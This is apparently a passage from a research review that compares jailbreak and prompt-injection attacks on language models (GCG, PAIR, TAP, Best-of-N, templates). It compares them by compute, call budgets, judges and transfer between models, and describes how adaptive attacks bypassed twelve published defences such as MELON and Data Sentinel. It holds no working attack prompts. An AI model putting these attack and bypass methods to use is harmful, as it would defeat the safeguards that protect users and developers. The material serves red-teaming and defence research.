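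The formula also gives the computation needed to prepare an attack using a surrogate model. A full GCG search, with 500 steps and 512 candidates per step on an 8-billion-parameter model, would use as much computation as about 11,000 template attempts. The attacker could then send the finished text to the target once.

### Attacks on the same computation scale

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR and a set of eight templates against ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 200 HarmBench requests and allowed at most ten steps per request. They measured the average computation spent per request, including failed requests, by the time an attack had succeeded on half of the requests.

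Some of the models show the effect of particular stages of training. Tulu3's developers released versions after supervised training on example replies (SFT), after training on preferences between replies (DPO) and after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check (RLVR). Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety. Each cell gives the ASR after ten steps, followed by the TFLOPs needed to break half the requests:

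| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 31%, never reached half | 42%, never reached half | 50%, 52 |
| Tulu3-8B-DPO | 52%, 521 | 75%, 80 | 67%, 41 |
| Tulu3-8B-RLVR | 54%, 504 | 79%, 72 | 90%, 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36%, never reached half | 98%, 31 | 86%, 21 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67%, 189 | 75%, 45 | 83%, 25 |

To break half the requests on Tulu3-8B-DPO, GCG needed over six times as much computation as PAIR and nearly 13 times as much as templates. Much of that gap arises because each GCG step takes more computation. Dividing the totals by the computation for one step on the base model suggests that GCG took about nine steps, PAIR seven and templates four or five. Templates broke half the requests first, but after ten steps PAIR had broken more requests than templates had.

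PAIR's results may be too high, because its attacker model can drift away from the original request. In an example the paper presents as a success, the first prompt is about how to download pirated material without getting caught. By the tenth step, the prompt is about how to set up a program for sharing open-source software, and the judge marks the harmless answer as unsafe. The judge's input included only the latest prompt and the reply, so it couldn't compare them with the original request. GCG and templates keep the request in the prompt, so they don't have this problem. TAP has an off-topic check to prevent it.

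Safety-focused reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B more resistant to PAIR but seems to have made it more vulnerable to GCG. PAIR's success fell from 98% to 75%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. On JailbreakBench, a second set of requests that partly overlaps with the first, PAIR fell from 96% to 74% and GCG rose from 28% to 63%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's suffixes. Mazeika and colleagues had seen the reverse with Mistral, which remained fairly easy to break with PAIR and TAP after they trained it against GCG.

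The rise for GCG may have little to do with gradients. GCG starts from a suffix of 20 identical tokens and changes one per step, so at least half remain after ten steps. SafeRL may respond badly to a request followed by meaningless text. Testing random suffixes on both models would show whether the gradient made a difference.

This way of counting can exaggerate a difference, as a comparison of model sizes shows. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half the requests against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5-billion version, while templates needed 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model is much better protected against GCG but nearly as vulnerable to templates.

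But each GCG step takes more computation on a larger model. By the paper's formula, a step takes about five times as much on the 7-billion-parameter version, so GCG needed only about four times as many steps. A template attempt takes almost the same computation on both versions, because most of it goes to running the same judge, so templates needed about two and a half times as many attempts. Size did help more against GCG, whose ASR fell from 99% to 73% while that of templates fell from 99% to 94%. But the increases in steps and attempts differ much less than the 20-fold and 2.8-fold increases in total computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) also found that larger models without explicit safety training are not consistently harder to attack, and that spending more computation on an attack raises its success smoothly.

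Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, put four kinds of attack on one FLOPs scale: optimisation, prompts refined by a model, repeated sampling and genetic search. They fitted each attack's progress with a saturating exponential, a curve that climbs quickly and then levels off. In its simplest form, that is

S(C) = a · (1 − e^(−C/b))

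where S is the success score, C is the computation spent, a is the level the attack eventually approaches and b sets how much computation it needs to get close. A low b means an efficient attack, and a high a means one that goes far in the end.

Prompt-based methods tended to be the most efficient. To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared updates made from the same state and found that prompt-based updates made better progress than optimisation-based ones. This fits Hofer and colleagues' view that TAP beat GCG because meaning matters more than exact tokens.

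In both studies, prompting therefore works better when the attacker has little computation available. An attack with a low b can also have a low a, so this doesn't show which attack succeeds on more requests in the end.

### Attacks with the same number of target calls

In a comparison by He and colleagues, each of 11 text-only attacks could make up to 100 calls to the target model per request. The attacks included PAIR, TAP, Best-of-N and three sets of handwritten templates. Those that needed an attacker model all used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o.

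On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. TAP does better in the first few calls because it builds on the target's replies, while Best-of-N keeps gaining from additional attempts. A single template succeeded on 62% of requests with one call, more than either method achieved after five.

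With the same budget, different attacks win on different models. With 100 calls each, Best-of-N beat TAP 71.0% to 22.5% on gpt-oss-120b but lost 54.5% to 85.0% on GPT-4o. Averaged over the five targets, the best set of eight templates reached 90.7%, Best-of-N 81.3%, TAP 70.3% and PAIR 60.8%.

ReNeLLM had the highest average, 98.7%. It uses an attacker model to rewrite the request and place it in a ready-made scenario. It needed 3.9 target calls on average, but it can call the attacker model several times before each one. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR generally needed more target calls than ReNeLLM and far fewer attacker calls. An attacker worried about losing an account would prefer ReNeLLM, while one paying for a hosted attacker model might prefer PAIR.

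He and colleagues also tested newer closed models with only 20 target calls, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench and a different judge. These models have since been superseded.

| Target | TAP | Best-of-N | Best eight templates | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 7% | 33% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 2% | 11% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 12% | 11% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60% | 33% | 86% | 96% |
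| gpt-oss-120b | 31% | 36% | 76% | 83% |

Best-of-N normally relies on hundreds or thousands of attempts, and it does badly on the closed models at this budget of 20 target calls. TAP reached 50% on GPT-5 but made an average of 45 calls to the attacker model, more than twice the limit on target calls, because it discards many candidates before they reach the target. A new attack by He and colleagues reached 85% on GPT-5 with an average of about seven calls to each model, so TAP's result is well below what is possible with 20 calls.

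An attack that uses many calls should also outperform the plain request sent the same number of times. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama-2-7B 100 times. No request succeeded on a single attempt, but after 100 attempts their strictest judge counted at least one success on 50% of requests. An informal check by hand found about 42%. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in the program that ran the model, so these successes didn't require a special setting.

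Repetition of this kind probably explains little of He and colleagues' results, because they set the temperature of their target models to zero, where an unchanged request mostly gets the same reply each time. On a real service with random sampling, all the text-only attacks might do somewhat better, and so would an attacker who only repeated the same request.

He and colleagues didn't test any white-box attacks, so their results can't show which family is better. Their measure would favor GCG run on a surrogate, because that attack would need only one call to the target if the finished suffix worked.

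### Why studies rank the attacks differently

Boreiko and colleagues ranked random search and GCG above PAIR, Hofer and colleagues ranked TAP above GCG, and Ehghaghi and colleagues found GCG less efficient than both attacks they compared it with. The studies differ in too many ways for a comparison of their headline figures to explain why the results differ. Experiments within single studies do isolate the effect of the attacker model and, for text-only attacks, the effect of the number of calls. They also show that the choice of judge can change a ranking.

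The two studies searched with very different budgets. Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped GCG after 1,280 evaluations, compared with up to 256,000 in a standard run. Boreiko and colleagues' random search against Llama-2-7B used a median of 3.42 × 10^16 FLOPs without a filter. That is at least 14 times the compute of ten GCG steps in the formula's worked example, and more than 50 times if the stated lengths are in characters. Templates and PAIR could well achieve more for the same compute at the small budgets in the first study, and token-by-token search at the large budgets in the second.

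For text-only attacks, changing the budget alone can reverse a ranking, as it does for TAP and Best-of-N on Llama-3.1-8B. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal between random alterations and a trained attacker. The evidence for GCG is weaker, because none of these studies ran GCG and PAIR on the same models from ten steps to several hundred and reported where one overtakes the other. Wang and colleagues come closest with their fitted curves, which suggest that GCG's poor efficiency isn't only due to stopping it early.

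**Strength of the attacker model.** Hofer and colleagues changed only the attacker model and found that universal TAP beat universal GCG on Qwen3-4B with GPT-5 but lost to it with GPT-5-mini. Boreiko and colleagues used Mixtral as the attacker for PAIR, while Ehghaghi and colleagues and He and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model. PAIR and TAP might have done considerably better in those three studies with a stronger attacker, but no one has repeated the comparisons with one.

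A template seems to take almost no effort because someone else has already written it. Neither FLOPs nor call counts include that work, as Boreiko et al. and He et al. acknowledge. None of these studies records how long the templates took to write or how many failed versions came first, so the data can't separate the effect of this work from other causes. The omission matters less if thousands of requests share one template, and more if developers quickly train models to refuse it.

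Boreiko and colleagues gave every target the same system prompt with safety instructions. With this prompt, Gemma-7B began to comply and then immediately refused, which it did not do without the prompt. This behavior would hurt an attack that targets the first token of the response more than one that rewrites the whole request. The prompt's effect on the ranking of attacks remains unknown because there is no full set of results for both conditions.

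**Age of the target.** Handwritten templates did much worse on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on older models, as expected if developers had trained against published attacks. But age can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI released gpt-oss and GPT-5 in the same month, and with the same eight templates, judge and requests, the ASR was 86% on gpt-oss-20b and 33% on GPT-5. The models also differ in size and training, and a hosted service may add filters, so the data don't isolate the effect of age.

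TAP succeeded on 50% of harmful requests to GPT-5 in the study by He and colleagues, but its injections succeeded less than 5% of the time on GPT-5 in tests by Hofer and colleagues. The attacker model can't explain this gap, since Hofer and colleagues used a much stronger one. Part of the gap probably comes from the difference in goal between extracting forbidden text and making an agent take an exact action. The scoring also differed. He and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of 20 replies succeeded, while Hofer and colleagues reran each finished injection and averaged the results.

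An attack's success also depends on the subject of the harmful request. Wang and colleagues found that misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm. On Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, templates needed about five times as much computation to succeed on half the harassment requests as on half the cybercrime requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that safety training covers some subjects far more thoroughly than others. The choice of requests can therefore raise or lower an ASR, but these results don't show that it changes which family of attacks does better.

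**Choice of judge.** Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B and scored the replies in three ways. GCG ran for 250 steps with 512 candidates each, and PAIR could make up to nine target calls. The figures below are averages over the three models, with 50 requests for each:

| Judge | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for refusal phrases | 91% | 66% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 46% | 21% |
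| Qwen3-30B with instructions to score refusal, detail and persuasiveness | 21% | 27% |

PAIR led GCG by 25 percentage points under the first two judges and trailed it by six under the last. The final difference is only nine successes out of 150, so GCG's lead could be chance, but chance is a much harder explanation for the loss of PAIR's large lead. PAIR also had the advantages of submitting up to three final prompts per request, against GCG's one, and of having Qwen3-30B guide its search. The test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the judge, because each scoring method chose among PAIR's replies differently.

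A translation attack in the same study shows how much a weak judge can overstate success. The attack, which puts requests into languages with little training data, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase filter and 2.7% according to Qwen3-30B. Of the 50 Vicuna replies that the researchers read, 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

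## Whether attacks found on one model work on another

GCG threatens closed models only if a suffix prepared on a surrogate also works on the target. If it does, the attacker can do all the searching in private and send one finished prompt, avoiding the failed attempts that might get an account banned. Otherwise, white-box attacks mainly endanger open models, whose safety training an attacker could remove anyway.

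A transfer rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the target model answers the same requests with no attack, and how often direct attacks on it succeed. Two of the six prompts that Ines found on Larch also worked on Alder. If Alder would have answered one of those requests without an attack, only one prompt transferred. And if the best direct attack on Alder succeeds on one request in ten, a low transfer rate may just mean that Alder is hard to break.

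### The 2023 result and the doubts about it

In the paper that introduced GCG, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of chat model built on Llama, and sent them to closed models. They tried several suffixes on each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. It succeeded on about 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, roughly half to GPT-4, 66% to PaLM 2 and 2% to Claude 2. The same requests seldom worked without a suffix. Keeping the weights secret seemed to offer little protection, except for Claude 2.

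Zou and colleagues suggested that the attack transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna's training data included conversations with ChatGPT. That can't be the whole explanation, since the attack succeeded more often on PaLM 2, a Google model, than on GPT-4.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) later tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent and much less dependable than earlier work had suggested. Models trained on preferences between replies were very hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes optimised on those same models, and much harder than models trained only on example replies.

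### Measurements on newer models

In the most informative recent test, Hofer and colleagues took prompt injections that GCG had optimised on Qwen3-4B and tried them, unchanged, on seven other models. They used 20 test cases and kept only those in which the injection had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. This selection is why the success rates in the first row are much higher than GCG's usual 23% or 24% on that model.

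| Target | Injection made for one case | Universal injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Hofer and colleagues conclude that whether an injection works on another model depends more on the model's family than on its size. The injections kept much of their success on a Qwen model nearly 60 times larger than the source, so size alone doesn't stop them. But the targets from the source's family were all open Qwen models, while the others were all closed models from leading American companies. The test therefore can't show whether the difference in success came from the model's family or from how well its developers had defended it. Trying the same injections on open Llama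 or Gemma models would have helped.

TAP succeeded less than 5% of the time even when it attacked GPT-5 directly. That rate is a better comparison for the transferred injections than the 61% on Qwen3-4B.

Some of the successes on the larger Qwen models may also have come from the attacker's instruction rather than from the tokens GCG optimised. Each injection contains the instruction in plain words, with optimised tokens on either side, and on Qwen3-4B the plain instruction alone worked about 11% of the time.

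Ehghaghi and colleagues measured transfer for ordinary jailbreaks, with Qwen3-8B as a stand-in for a closed model. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The paper's set-up description gives the source model as Tulu3-8B-DPO, but its results text, charts and both results tables give Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is much more likely to be right. The suffixes therefore probably transferred within one family, from a small, older Qwen model to a newer one. Tulu3 comes from another developer and builds on Llama, so transfer from it would have crossed between families.

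If the source was Qwen2.5-0.5B, these suffixes had barely been optimised. GCG succeeded on 99% of the HarmBench requests on that model, and the paper's cost figures imply that half of them succeeded within about two steps. Many of the suffixes must therefore have been almost entirely the identical tokens that the search starts with. The 15% is weak evidence about how well a properly optimised suffix would transfer, and some of those requests might have succeeded on Qwen3-8B without a suffix.

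Success on Qwen3-8B rose over the first few steps and then levelled off. Ehghaghi and colleagues take this to mean that the quality of the suffix and the resistance of the target limit success, and that more computation can't raise that limit. But each search stops at its first success on the source model, and nearly all of them had stopped after a few steps. A larger budget therefore produced few new suffixes to try, which may be a simpler explanation for the levelling off.

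### Easy targets and similar models

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, ran transfer tests among about 20 open models, most with around 7 billion parameters. For each source model they optimised suffixes for 100 harmful requests, with 500 steps of GCG per request, and then tried them on every other model. This is a small part of the results, with the source in each row and the target in each column:

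| Source | Mistral-7B | NeuralChat | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 72% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 20% | 82% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 34% | 72% | 8% | 23% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27% | 73% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma-7B | 24% | 80% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Success depended far more on the target model than on the model used to produce the suffix. Suffixes from every source worked on NeuralChat, a chat model derived from Mistral, but almost none worked on Llama-3-8B. The strangest result is in the fourth row, where the suffixes GCG produced on Llama-3-8B worked on 73% of requests to NeuralChat, though GCG almost never succeeded on Llama-3-8B itself. They can't have exploited a weakness that the two models share, because GCG hadn't found one on Llama-3-8B. More likely, NeuralChat refuses so weakly that almost any distracting text will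 work, or none is needed. The results don't include a success rate for requests without a suffix, which would have settled this.

The source does matter for some targets. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B worked on 23% of requests to that model, while suffixes from elsewhere almost never did. (The figures for Vicuna look low. Xu and colleagues measured 98% for GCG on Vicuna-7B, against 17% here, so the judging was probably much stricter.)

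Wertheizer and colleagues explain transfer by the similarity of the models' internal representations. To measure similarity, they gave two models the same harmful prompts and recorded the activations halfway through each model. For each model they computed a matrix K that records how alike its activations are for every pair of prompts, after subtracting the averages. The similarity of the two models is then

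CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √(tr(K₁K₁) · tr(K₂K₂))

where tr(K₁K₂) multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. CKA stands for centred kernel alignment. It is 1 if both models arrange the prompts in the same pattern and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Because it compares patterns and not individual activations, it works for models of different sizes.

Within model families, similarity measured by CKA had a rank correlation of +0.91 with transfer rate, so more similar pairs nearly always had higher transfer rates. Across families, the correlation was −0.34. Three other similarity measures also correlated positively with transfer within families and negatively across them. An attacker who uses an open model to develop attacks on GPT-5 or Claude is working across families, where this evidence suggests that greater similarity doesn't predict greater success.

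Even the +0.91 is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it could come from differences between model families. Of the 26 pairs of models behind it, 15 come from the Mistral family, whose members are almost identical by this measure and mostly easy to jailbreak. The rest come from two families whose members are a little less alike and mostly harder to jailbreak. If every Mistral pair ranked above every other pair on both counts, and the two rankings were unrelated within each group, the correlation would still be about 0.73.

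Wertheizer and colleagues also left out Hermes-2, a Mistral derivative, because it didn't fit. Its representations closely resemble those of its relatives, and its suffixes worked well on them, but theirs seldom worked on it. With Hermes-2 included, the correlation drops to 0.78. The exclusion is hard to justify, because a model that resists suffixes from models it closely resembles is evidence against the theory.

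The researchers also trained Mistral-7B so that its representations of harmful prompts moved away from those of another model, and the success rate of transferred attacks fell from about 36% to about 1%. This doesn't show that similar representations had made the attacks transfer, because the training also pushed the model towards refusal. When the researchers removed the part that separated the representations and kept the rest, transferred attacks stopped working altogether. The model also refused many more harmless requests, so separating the representations had helped to keep it useful.

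Near-copies seem to share weaknesses. Starling and OpenChat, two of the Mistral derivatives, are indistinguishable on one of the other measures. OpenChat's suffixes worked on 78% of requests to Starling, and Starling's on 73% of requests to OpenChat, about as well as each model's suffixes worked on the model itself. Suffixes from most other sources worked on only 35% to 58% of requests to the same two models. For models that are related but less alike, the target's resistance explains more about whether an attack transfers than similarity does.

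### Suffixes that carry over to new requests

A suffix found for one request can also work on other requests to the same model. Researchers often discuss this together with transfer between models, and the same suffix may do both, but much of the work on why suffixes transfer covers only transfer between requests.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small open models, 100 for every request in JailbreakBench, and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. They began from the refusal direction, v, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Coalson and Hong had erased a pattern of this kind to make models comply. Ball and colleagues then measured how far a suffix moves a request away from refusal:

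push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨aₛ, v⟩

Here a is the model's activation for the bare request, and aₛ is its activation with the suffix added. The angle brackets denote how far an activation points along v, so a large push means the suffix has removed much of what marks the request as harmful.

Push predicted success better than any other property of a suffix. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama-3.2-1B and about 35 on Llama-2-7B. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation on every model. A suffix made for a request about hacking is therefore about as likely to work on a request about poisons as on another request about hacking.

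The test of cause and effect was less decisive. Ball and colleagues changed GCG's objective to reward push and ran it on Llama-3.2-1B, using 20 requests that the model refused without a suffix. The average success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting but fell to about 1% at the strongest settings.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the suffixes with the strongest influence on the last few tokens before the reply work on the widest range of requests. In a sample of 350 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, the rank correlation between influence and range was 0.55. The correlation persisted among attempts that ended in a refusal, so the influence isn't just a by-product of success. Rewarding this influence during the search gave a clearer gain than Ball and colleagues got from push. The share of requests on which an average suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B,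 but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

These two explanations probably describe the same process, since a suffix that crowds out the harmful request would also move the activations away from refusal.

Neither study explains much about transfer between models. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied only transfer to new requests. Ball and colleagues tested one pair of models in both directions, and suffixes made on Llama-3.2-1B worked far better on Qwen2.5-3B than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama. Push again predicted which suffixes would succeed on Qwen, but they measured it inside Qwen. That shows how a transferred suffix succeeds, but not why text optimised on a Llama model should move Qwen's activations in the right direction. An attacker also can't use push to predict success on a closed model, because its activations are hidden.

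GCG may also overfit, so that a long search fits the suffix too closely to one request or model for it to work on others. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest this happens with new requests. They applied each of 15 suffixes to 29 unrelated requests on Mistral-7B. Suffixes with a high final loss, which would count as failures in GCG, succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss.

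The percentages are consistent with only three suffixes in the high-loss group, and one of those worked on 27 of the 29 requests. The 15 suffixes also came from five different source models, and a loss of 2 may not reflect the same quality of search on each. Another test in the paper varied only the length of the search on Mistral-7B. Suffixes from ten steps of GCG carried over to new requests 30% of the time, and suffixes from 500 steps did so 36% of the time. If long searches overfitted badly, the rate should have fallen. The test suggests that most of the benefit comes very early in the search, unless Mistral would have answered many of these requests anyway.

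The injection tests better support a weaker version of the idea. The universal injections did worse than the single-case ones on Qwen3-4B but better on every other Qwen model. On Qwen3-32B, they kept about three-quarters of their success, compared with two-fifths for the single-case injections. Text that has to work on many tasks may rely less on quirks of one model. Both kinds failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so overfitting to a single case can't explain the difference between the closed models and Qwen.

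### Readable prompts

Prompts in ordinary language should transfer between models better than strings of odd tokens. Competent models interpret a false claim of authority or a fictional scenario in much the same way, while the effect of a token string depends on how a particular model represents it.

Handwritten templates give some support to this, since each was written without using the target model. In the tests by He and colleagues, the best eight templates succeeded on 11% to 33% of requests to the three closed models, a higher rate than GCG's injections achieved on any closed model. The comparison is rough, because jailbreaks and injections have different goals and people may have written the templates for earlier models from the same companies.

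Injections written in readable text can also fail to transfer between models. Hofer and colleagues cite a large public red-teaming competition, reported by Dziemian and colleagues in 2026, in which 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen all failed on every closed model. If those 95 were a fair sample, the transfer rate is probably below about 3%. Qwen3-4B often obeys crude claims of authority, so an attacker who practises on it has little reason to discover the subtler injections that work on GPT-5.

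Hofer and colleagues say that attacks optimised on small open models don't transfer to GPT-5, but they measured this only for GCG. They never tried the injections that TAP had found on Qwen3-4B against GPT-5. They did test whether TAP's universal injections work on new tasks for the same model, by preparing them on three of AgentDojo's settings and holding back the fourth, travel booking. On Qwen3-4B, the injections did almost as well in travel booking as in the other three settings. On GPT-5, they never worked in travel booking, even though TAP had prepared them on GPT-5 itself. Readable text can evidently overfit too, at least to the kind of task.

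The advantage of generate-and-test attacks on a closed model may therefore come more from being able to search directly on that model than from how well the resulting text transfers between models.

Some evidence, however, suggests that attacks do transfer between models. A September 2026 CyberScoop interview, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, includes testimony that jailbreaks found on small open models also worked on frontier systems. Hofer and colleagues also mention AutoInject, a 2026 method that uses reinforcement learning to produce transferable prompt-injection suffixes and had high success rates on several frontier models.

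Testimony of this kind is compatible with the low rates in controlled tests. If someone tries 50 prompts, each with an independent 2% chance of working on the target, there is a 64% chance that at least one will work. In practice the chances won't be independent, because a target that resists one prompt will tend to resist similar ones, so the real figure would be lower. Still, a practitioner may remember the one prompt that worked, while the success rate in a controlled test also includes the 49 that failed. The testimony is therefore evidence that such transfer happens, but it can't be used to estimate how often without a count of the failures.

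### Surrogates that resemble the target

If near-copies share their weaknesses, an attacker's best surrogate is the model most similar to the target. When a company builds its product by further training an open model, attackers can download that open model and use it as the surrogate. The results for Starling and OpenChat suggest that suffixes found this way could work almost as well on the product.

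If a model has no open relative, an attacker could try to make one by collecting the model's replies and training an open model to imitate them. Vicuna is an accidental example, since its training data came from ChatGPT. The 2023 results on GPT-3.5 are the best reason to think that this helps, but they are not strong evidence, because the same suffixes also did well on PaLM 2, whose replies Vicuna wasn't trained on. A copy that gives similar answers may also represent harmful requests differently inside, and a GCG suffix acts on those internal representations. Collecting the replies takes many calls to the target, which gives up some of the secrecy that makes transfer attractive. Ordinary questions would attract less attention than repeated attacks, but they might teach the copy little about how the target refuses.

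Hofer and colleagues suggest optimising on several source models at once, as Zou and colleagues did, because their test used only Qwen3-4B. This is difficult with GCG because its gradient scores the tokens of one model's vocabulary, and models from different developers usually divide text into different tokens. The problem did not arise with Vicuna and Guanaco, which both inherited Llama's vocabulary. A search without gradients may have an advantage here, because it can compare whole texts by their loss on each model, however each model divides them into tokens. Hofer and colleagues note that the method of Nurlanov and colleagues transfers to closed models across different vocabularies.

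None of these transfer tests used gpt-oss as the source model. It comes from the same developer as GPT-5 and came out in the same month, so it would be a better test than Qwen3-4B of whether a related open model puts a closed model at risk.

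## Tests in which the attacker adapts to a defence

An attack prepared on one model often fails on another, and that failure is weak evidence that the second model is safe. Tests of defences run into the same problem, because developers often try a new defence against published attacks that somebody wrote before it existed. With n requests and one old attack for each, such a test measures

fixed ASR = (1/n) · Σ S(xᵢ, aᵢ)

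where S is 1 if attack aᵢ works on request xᵢ with the defence in place, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who knows about the defence can choose the attack afterwards, which changes the measure to

adaptive ASR = (1/n) · Σ max S(xᵢ, a)

where the maximum covers every attack a that the attacker can find within the available budget. The old attacks are among them, so the adaptive ASR is never lower than the fixed one. It can be far higher, and the fixed figure gives no indication of how much.

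*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests several defences on Qwen3-4B against fixed and adaptive attacks. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks failed to stop as many as half of the adaptive ones. According to Nasr and colleagues, a defence that stops almost every attack in a public test often turns out to be unusually easy to defeat with a new one.

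### What adapting involves

An attacker adapts a generate-and-test attack to a defence mainly by changing the feedback. When Nasr and colleagues searched for injections that would get past a detector, they passed the detector's verdict and confidence score back to the model writing the candidates.

Data Sentinel required a bigger change. This defence asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspicious text, and rejects the text if the model fails to repeat it. The attacker therefore has to mislead the target while leaving the second model undisturbed. The reward for the reinforcement-learning attack combined the two goals, and the attacker model learned to reduce

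cost = PPL(attacker's chosen output) + 1.5 · PPL(secret key)

where PPL is perplexity, measured on the target for the first term and on the second model for the other.

A white-box attacker can adapt to a defence by changing the loss, the starting text or the number of tokens, as Boreiko and colleagues did when they adapted GCG to a filter for improbable text. Without such changes, a defence may leave GCG stuck at a point where no single token swap helps, even though the attack can look adaptive because it computes the defended model's own gradients.

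*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) shows that a standard test can underestimate how well attacks work against a defence. It examines StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. Their published success rates were based mainly on a single injected instruction to print one word. On a more varied benchmark, a version of GCG adapted to the defences scored about 0.20 higher than the existing version, on a scale from 0 to 1.

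### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some add instructions to the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Others train the model on examples of attacks, put a separate classifier in front of it, or rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know.

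| Defence | Type | Attacks used | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Search, people | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Search, people | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Reinforcement learning, gradients | 98%, 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Search, people | 96% |
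| Protect AI | Filter | Search, people | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Search, people | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search, people | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Search, people | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Secret | Search, people | 89% |

(Where people also took part, the percentage is for the search alone. The search results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the defence added, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a trained version of Llama-3.3-70B.)

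The table can't be used to rank the attack families, because the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and used different benchmarks for different defences. RPO is the only defence for which they report both a gradient attack and another automated attack, and the two did almost equally well.

Nasr and colleagues nevertheless call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text, because the space of possible prompts is huge and small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably, they argue. They may be right about GCG, but their own experiments barely test the claim. They used a gradient attack on only one defence, following the original GCG implementation, and it succeeded.

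The search succeeded more often against MELON when the attacker model knew how the defence worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker model had no description of MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. Given a full description, the model soon learned to write injections that behave differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%.

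The defences gave some protection on GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without any defence, 56% with Model Armor, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which fits their results on the other models but not on this one. They think a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

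A defence that eventually fails may still be useful if it makes attacks much slower. On one task in the study's contest for human attackers, about one submission in nine succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode with no defence, compared with about one in 250 with MELON in place. That difference would matter to an attacker who risks losing an account. But some success rates in the same contest were higher with a defence than without one, so these rates depend heavily on who was trying and how hard.

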